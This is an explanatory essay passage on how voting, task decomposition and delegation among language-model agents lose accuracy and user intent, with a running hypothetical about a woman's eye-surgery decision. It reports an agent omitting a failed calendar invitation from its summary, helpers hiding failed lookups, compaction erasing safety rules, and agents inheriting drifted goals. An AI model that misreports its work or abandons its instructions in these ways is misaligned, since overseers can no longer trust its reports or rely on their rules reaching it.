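Voting stays cheap only if the system votes on small steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per move, the paper's formula implies that calls of 1,000 moves each would cost a little under twice as much in total as calls of one move. Calls of 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much, because two calls would almost never agree on all 10,000 moves.

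### Discarding suspicious answers

The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one wrong answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a stack, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

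Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they mattered for errors shared by several calls. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. There were many more such moves when long answers were counted as votes and badly formatted ones were repaired. Discarding both kinds of answer left fewer such moves.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. Some calls read a stack upside down, mistook its bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto the stack. Some of them wrote the 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the same misreading split the wrong votes between two answers. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

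Before the full run, the researchers tested 10,000 random moves twice and found no move that was wrong both times. This was weak evidence that errors are independent. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and even if one error in ten always recurred, the two runs would share no errors about a third of the time. The full run is a much better test. A wrong answer never won the vote in more than a million moves, so moves on which the model reliably prefers a wrong answer are probably rarer than three in a million.

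### When the calls agree on a wrong move

Voting may work unusually well on the Towers of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a related test in which models, again given the method, had to list the first moves for ten disks with randomly shuffled labels. Their failures were consistent with an accumulation of small random errors, the kind that voting removes.

*LEAD* (2026) tests the same voting rule, with the same lead of three, on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two colors of checkers have to swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. Most moves are easy, but on a few hard ones the model keeps making the same mistake, so the calls converge on the wrong move and a larger voting budget doesn't help. Having the model look ahead before it commits to a move worked better.

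Judgments in general are probably closer to the hard moves. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain if infinitely many AI agents voted, using correlations measured between open-weight models from different developers. For agents that are right 80 percent of the time, 21 to 90 percent of a single agent's error would remain, so the error rate would fall from 20 percent to between 4 and 18 percent. These figures come from a simplified model, but copies of one person would presumably be even more alike than models from different developers. If the agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign of a shared mistake.

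Voting also takes many more votes when each answer is only slightly better than a guess. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if single answers are right 55 percent of the time, getting the error below one in 1,000 takes about 1,400 votes, or a few dozen calls with a good checker. Hannah has no such checker for her dread. Stopping once one answer has a set lead would take about 350 votes on average, but only if the errors are independent.

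### Where Hannah's question differs

Every position in the puzzle has exactly one right move, so a program can count identical answers. But copies of Hannah might answer in different words, such as "wait a year", "not yet" or "see what the new lasers can do". Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which answers mean the same thing. That decision could settle Hannah's vote, since the operation may lose if "not yet" counts as a refusal but win if the phrase counts as consent to a later date.

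The position of the 20 disks also contains all the information the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues used a program that rejected any answer in which the numbers from 1 to 20 did not each appear exactly once, so a position with a missing disk never reached the next call. But no program can check whether a summary of what Hannah cares about has left something out.

The researchers supplied the strategy to test execution separately from insight, their term for finding a plan. They warn that insights may involve uncertainty that more votes can't remove. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they left the plan to the model. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to five levels deep. As the researchers raised the number of votes required, the system eventually solved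 every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six digits. The calls formed a small tree much like HCH, and the system chose its own sub-questions. But the standard method for multiplication appears many times in any model's training data, while there is no standard method for dividing Hannah's decision.

Discarding long answers would do the most harm. In the puzzle, a long answer usually means the model is confused, but a copy of Hannah who writes four pages may have noticed that the question is hard. Suppose six of ten copies quickly put a price on getting rid of the glasses, and the other four write at length about losing her sight. If the system discards the long answers, the six-to-four vote becomes unanimous.

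### Errors in splitting, solving and merging

In a tree, unlike in the million-step chain, someone has to split each question and merge the answers. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy of splitting, merging, and solving the smallest parts. The model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, had to pick out a particular letter, such as the third, from each word in a list. It could split the list, answer for each part, and join the results. The table shows the accuracy of each kind of step, and of the final answer, when the worked examples in the prompt came from other tasks.

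| Words in list | Splitting | Solving | Merging | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 70 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 28% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

Final accuracy falls much faster than the accuracy of any one step because a long list needs many steps. For example, if the model cuts 90 words into eight parts and joins them two at a time, it needs eight solutions and seven merges. With solutions right 90 percent of the time, merges right 81 percent of the time, and independent errors, all fifteen steps are right about 10 percent of the time (0.9⁸ × 0.81⁷), close to the measured 11 percent. Even so, for lists of 20 words or more, splitting did better than having the model answer the whole question many times and choose the most consistent answer.

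Merging was the weakest step on long lists, although it involved little more than copying letters in order. When the prompt contained worked examples of the same task, the model merged 90-word lists correctly 94 percent of the time and got the final answer right 45 percent of the time. It also made about ten calls per problem instead of 26, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues proved that, if no later step repairs an error, splitting a problem can help only under two conditions. Splitting and merging must together succeed more often than solving the whole problem directly, and each part must be easier than the whole. Long lists of letters meet both conditions. Hannah's decision may fail the first, because the copy who merges the reports still has to weigh a small chance of blindness against years of wearing glasses, which was the hard part of the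 original question. That copy does have better facts than Hannah had at the start.

Their system could sometimes repair errors, because the prompt for merging included an instruction to fix any mistakes found in the sub-answers. In one example, a sub-question left out the list it referred to, which made its answer useless, along with the next answer, which depended on it. The model at the root detected that the list was missing, set both answers aside and solved the whole problem itself. But ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong letter in a sub-answer, often carried through to the final result.

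A parent can therefore recover if the fault is obvious and she could have done the whole task alone. Hannah would notice if a report on lens prices contained no prices. But the copy at the top of a deep tree usually can't answer the whole question herself.

### Throwing away the working

Each call in the million-step puzzle passed on its move and the new position, and the system dropped the rest of its text. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) use the same approach in a tree of calls in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Their model can call itself on a sub-task, and that call works separately and returns only its answer. They prove that a system with room for S tokens at a time can in principle solve any problem whose computing time grows exponentially with S, provided the calls can nest deeply enough. If the number of levels is fixed, the system can do no more than one that keeps summarizing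 its own notes. The proof shows that a model capable of this exists, but it gives no error rate for a trained one.

Yang and colleagues argue that discarding a sub-task's working also limits how far errors spread, because a confused passage in one sub-task can't mislead its parent or the other sub-tasks. They describe this as partial mitigation. A mistake that changes the sub-task's answer still reaches the parent.

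One of their experiments shows how much the kind of mistake matters. A small model had to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfied a set of logical conditions. Each call tried a value for one variable and handed the rest of the problem to another call, which reported yes or no. A false "yes" does the most damage, because every call above accepts it without trying the other value. A false "no" matters only if the solution lay in that branch and the other branch has none. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model answered 98 percent of the easy problems correctly, 95 percent of the medium ones and 64 percent of the hard ones, which were longer than any it had trained on.

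In a second experiment, a tiny recursive model learned to analyze positions in Go on a four-by-four board. On positions that needed longer searches than those in its training, it reproduced the entire search correctly 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a model that kept all its working in view. It's unclear how much of this gain came from containing errors, because the recursive model also had far less text to read at each step, at most 54 tokens instead of more than 16,000.

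Discarding each copy's reasoning would protect Hannah's tree against some of the mistaken arguments copies might pass to one another. If a copy persuaded herself that dread is never a reason for anything, she would send up only a yearly price for getting rid of the glasses, so her argument couldn't persuade the copy above. But the copy above could have rejected the argument if she had read it, and without seeing it she has no reason to reject the price.

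## What AI systems lose when they hand work to one another

In the million-step puzzle, a program checked that no disk was missing before the next call saw the position. Office work rarely has such a check. Someone may ask a model to rearrange a set of accounts, skim the result, and give it to a model again for the next job. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that even the three strongest models they tested had damaged about a quarter of a document's content after twenty such jobs.

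### Splitting a ledger and putting it back together

Scoring edits in 52 professional fields would normally require experts to write out the correct results. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every instruction with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits the accounts of Hack Club, a nonprofit, into a file for each kind of expense, then merges the files into a single list in date order. A perfect model ends up with the original accounts. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so the model that merged the files never saw the original list. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits.

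The documents were real, in formats from crystallography to music notation. For each field, a program compared the final document with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it. A model that left every document alone would have scored perfectly, so the researchers also checked that the models attempted the edits.

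The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the 19 models. The "steady loss" column gives the score calculated to remain after 20 edits if every round trip lost the same share as the first. A severe failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | Steady loss | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 | 38% |
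| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 | 72% |

Scores fall smoothly on average, but not in individual runs. In most round trips the models reproduced the document almost perfectly, and severe failures caused about 80 percent of the total damage. Gemini lost an average of 19 points per run, 86 percent of it to severe failures. The 38 percent of its runs that had a severe failure lost an average of roughly 43 points to such failures, while smaller errors took fewer than three points from the average run. Stronger models made fewer severe errors and made them later, but were no better at avoiding small ones.

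The strongest models also made errors that are harder to spot. They mostly kept every entry but changed the contents of some, whereas weaker models mostly deleted material, which a reader might notice by counting the entries.

The damage was worse in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91 percent of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60 percent in documents ten times as long. Removing related papers that the model didn't need raised its score by less than half a point after two edits and by six points after 20. When the researchers extended the runs to 100 edits, the losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60 percent. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores by another six points on average, though the researchers note that their tool setup was simple.

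Models also did much worse on edits that reorganize a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, than on local changes to the text. A tree of copies splits and merges work at every level. Python programs fared better than other material, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost completely. The best model reached 98 percent, the researchers' threshold for trusting it with delegated work, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

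GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026. The version of GPT 4o in the test is 16 months older and kept only 15 percent, so newer models probably lose less than a quarter. Hannah's tree would also have fewer handovers, because an answer passes through seven levels rather than 20 edits.

However, the score weights each line by its share of the document. Suppose Hannah writes a hundred lines of notes for her copies, including the line "Never weigh my sight against money". A copy who reorganizes the notes and drops the word "Never" keeps more than 99 percent of the text but reverses the most important instruction.

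### Asking for a song instead of a book

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied a setup much closer to HCH than the document test, in which nobody asked anyone a question. One model, the orchestrator, split a request into parts and sent each part to a helper, another instance of the same model that could search the web. Each helper started with only the orchestrator's question and sent back only a final answer. Except that a model replaces the person, this is weak HCH with one level below the root.

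The requests were easy to divide because each was for several independent facts, such as the publication years of five books or last year's economic growth in four countries. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, and compared each orchestrator with a single instance that searched the web itself. For facts older than the models' training data, both arrangements were right 77 percent of the time. For newer facts, the single instance was right 75 percent of the time and the orchestrator that had to delegate was right 66 percent of the time. The single instance did better in 21 of 32 comparisons, though Qwen, the weaker of the open models, usually did better with helpers.

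Many errors began with the wording of the question. One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its helper for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the helper correctly answered 2015. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked about a film. The book appeared three times in the helper's search results, but the helper guessed 1913. When GPT-5 added the type of work to a question about a recent title, the type was correct only 4 to 6 percent of the time.

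Hannah's copies can do the same thing to one another. If the root asks how much she minds her glasses and the copy below turns this into a question about money, a third copy can answer accurately with a yearly price, and the mistake is in the question she was given.

Telling the orchestrator never to add anything would not solve the problem, because additions often help. For a 2016 book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator named the author, Kristen Ashley, which led the helper to the right work. Additions help when the orchestrator knows the subject and do harm when it doesn't, and the helper can't tell from the question which is the case.

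Information was also lost when helpers reported back. The models often couldn't open websites. An instance working alone saw the error message, tried another source, and still answered 73 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 54 percent when it had helpers. In one case a helper couldn't open the World Bank's site and didn't mention it, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

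Telling the helpers to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures from 35 to 44 percent, compared with 89 percent when it worked alone. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 73 to 64 percent. Telling models not to repeat searches hardly changed how often they did. If the helpers sent back everything they had read and done, the orchestrator would lose the main advantage of delegating, which is having less to read. Armstrong described the same problem with passing the entire context down.

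A parent checks the answers she receives to protect the tree from errors, but she can only check them against what she already knows. In one run, a helper correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and concluded that the helper was wrong. Orchestrators rarely rejected correct answers outright (0.3 percent or less), but they sent the question out again after 6 to 9 percent of correct answers.

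### The article that never arrived

An orchestrator with web access could have done its helpers' work itself. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models in a simulated company where agents can't do each other's work. Its 11 agents belong to six departments, and each can use only its own department's systems and shared ones such as email. To publish a help article, for example, a customer support agent has to ask the agent in charge of the knowledge base.

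The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 percent of the 300 tasks. Strong models often did more than 80 percent of the individual roles correctly, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from the handovers between roles. The gap between those two rates doesn't prove this on its own, because three roles that each succeed 80 percent of the time, independently, would all succeed only 51 percent of the time even if every handover were perfect.

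Their individual cases are better evidence. A frequent failure was a request that lacked something the receiving agent needed. In one case, an agent asked for a help article to be published but didn't send the text. The receiving agent asked for it but got no reply before the process ended. In another, a software developer agent asked a tester to change a file on a code branch (a separate working copy) that didn't exist yet. The developer later created the branch but never repeated the request. Some agents skipped the handover and tried to do a colleague's job without the tools for it.

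Success also fell unevenly along the chain. Of the workflows with three stages, 77 percent were still correct after the first stage, 61 percent after the second and 25 percent after the third. About six in ten of the workflows that reached the third stage intact failed there, compared with two in ten at the second. The third stage often requires an agent to combine the earlier results, send messages about them and brief another agent. Approval requests, which specialists judge against company policy, failed most at the second stage.

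Some failures at the end had causes other than missing information. GPT 5.4 had to add a meeting to the calendar with the identifier "alice-primary", but it used Alice's email address as the identifier. The calendar system returned an error because no such calendar existed. The model continued with the remaining steps and left the meeting out of its final summary, so a manager who read only the summary would not have known that the invitation never went out.

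### Notes written from earlier notes

It is harder for an agent to hand over something it hasn't understood yet than a text it already has. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains of agents that explore unfamiliar worlds and try to work out their rules, each leaving a short note for the next. The chains lost knowledge with every model tested. An agent that saw something odd but couldn't explain it tended to leave it out of its note, so the next agent had nothing to compare its own odd observation with. The tree that summarized the detective novel lost the left-handed match in the same way.

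Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the agents wrote from the full record, still within the 300-character limit, the two strongest models regained 70 and 82 percent of what they had lost in the worlds with the largest losses. This supports the earlier suggestion that copies attach a pointer to the original source. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which people played a video game in chains, each leaving a message after two lives. The chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives, so a chain of short-lived players doesn't have to lose much.

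The same mechanism can remove instructions. When the record of a long task grows too large, many AI systems replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that work on long tasks, discusses a study called "Governance Decay", which found that compaction can silently erase safety rules an agent received at the start. A summary keeps what seems relevant to the task, and a safety rule can seem irrelevant until the agent is about to break it. If Hannah's copies have spent forty pages on lens prices, the summary could easily omit a line about never trading her sight for money.

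Designers can protect a rule by putting it in a fixed list that accompanies every handover, with a digital signature to show that nobody has altered it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that an agent first has to extract the list from the user's request, and if the list is incomplete, the signature only guarantees that everyone receives the same incomplete list. The paper also reports that several studies in 2026 found that dividing work among agents loses some of the user's requirements even when nobody is attacking the system.

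An agent's goal can also change even when its instructions stay the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which models trade stocks to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they received a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction. The same could happen in strong HCH, where copies share a memory. If one copy starts treating the surgery question as a way to save money, it leaves sensible-looking work in that memory, and later copies who read it may adopt the same goal.

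The goal in that simulation came from the researchers, and none of the models is a copy of the person giving the orders. This difference matters most when an instruction is vague or missing. A copy of Hannah who receives a poor instruction can fall back on Hannah's own feelings about her eyes, but an AI helper falls back on habits from its training. Chen and colleagues discuss a mathematical analysis of this effect, in which agents with different roles act almost identically because general habits from training outweigh the brief description of each role. An ideal HCH should therefore lose less of a person's values than these systems do. A tree of models trained to imitate Hannah would lie somewhere in between, depending on how well they imitate her when nobody has told them what she wants.

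### Three percent at every step

A simple way to estimate such losses is to assume that every handover preserves the same share of the user's intent and loses a share δ. After n handovers the share that remains is

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

If δ is 3 percent, for example, five handovers lose 14.1 percent of the intent and ten lose 26.3 percent. The 3 percent is an assumption, and the losses are calculated from it rather than measured.

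*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a version of the formula for a single yes-or-no vote passed along a chain of agents. If each step weakens the vote by the same factor, the final signal is the original one multiplied by that factor once per step. The constant factor is again an assumption. The paper concludes that, in practice, a chain helps only if its agents add new evidence, for example by looking something up.

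*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) comes closest to a measurement. It draws on 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems, labeled by type of failure, and estimates that about one brief in sixteen (roughly 6 percent) misdirects the receiving agent, twice the assumed rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one bad brief would be 28 percent over five handovers and 48 percent over ten.

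The estimate of one in sixteen is fragile. The labels apply to whole runs, so the paper had to count the handovers in each run and assume that each was equally likely to fail. Three of the seven systems recorded no handovers, and the figure depends largely on two of the others. A simpler fit to the pooled data gave one in ten. The paper combines its estimate with a much larger loss from summarizing and calculates that a system with two tiers of agents keeps 54 percent of a single agent's yield, one with three tiers 29 percent, and one with four 15 percent. Bad briefs account for only a small part of that decline.

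Measured losses don't follow the formula closely. In the document test, a constant loss would have left GPT 5.4 with 56 percent of the content after 20 edits, but it kept 72 percent. Part of the reason may be that some documents were easy to damage and lost most of their content early, while others stayed almost intact. In the simulated company the formula underestimated the losses, because nobody could have predicted from the first two stages of a workflow how often the third would fail. Chen and colleagues regard constant, independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed baseline. They cite Vending-Bench, a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, with no clear connection to the model's memory filling up.

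The formula is also ambiguous when the agents pass on a value. Hannah's rule about her sight either reaches a copy or it doesn't, so δ has to mean the chance that a handover loses the rule. In the tree of 3,280 nodes, if each handover has a 3 percent chance of losing the rule, it fails to reach about 19 percent of the copies on the bottom level, or about 420 out of 2,187. The copies missing the rule would be clustered, because if one of the three copies just below the root leaves it out, all 729 bottom copies in her branch work without it.
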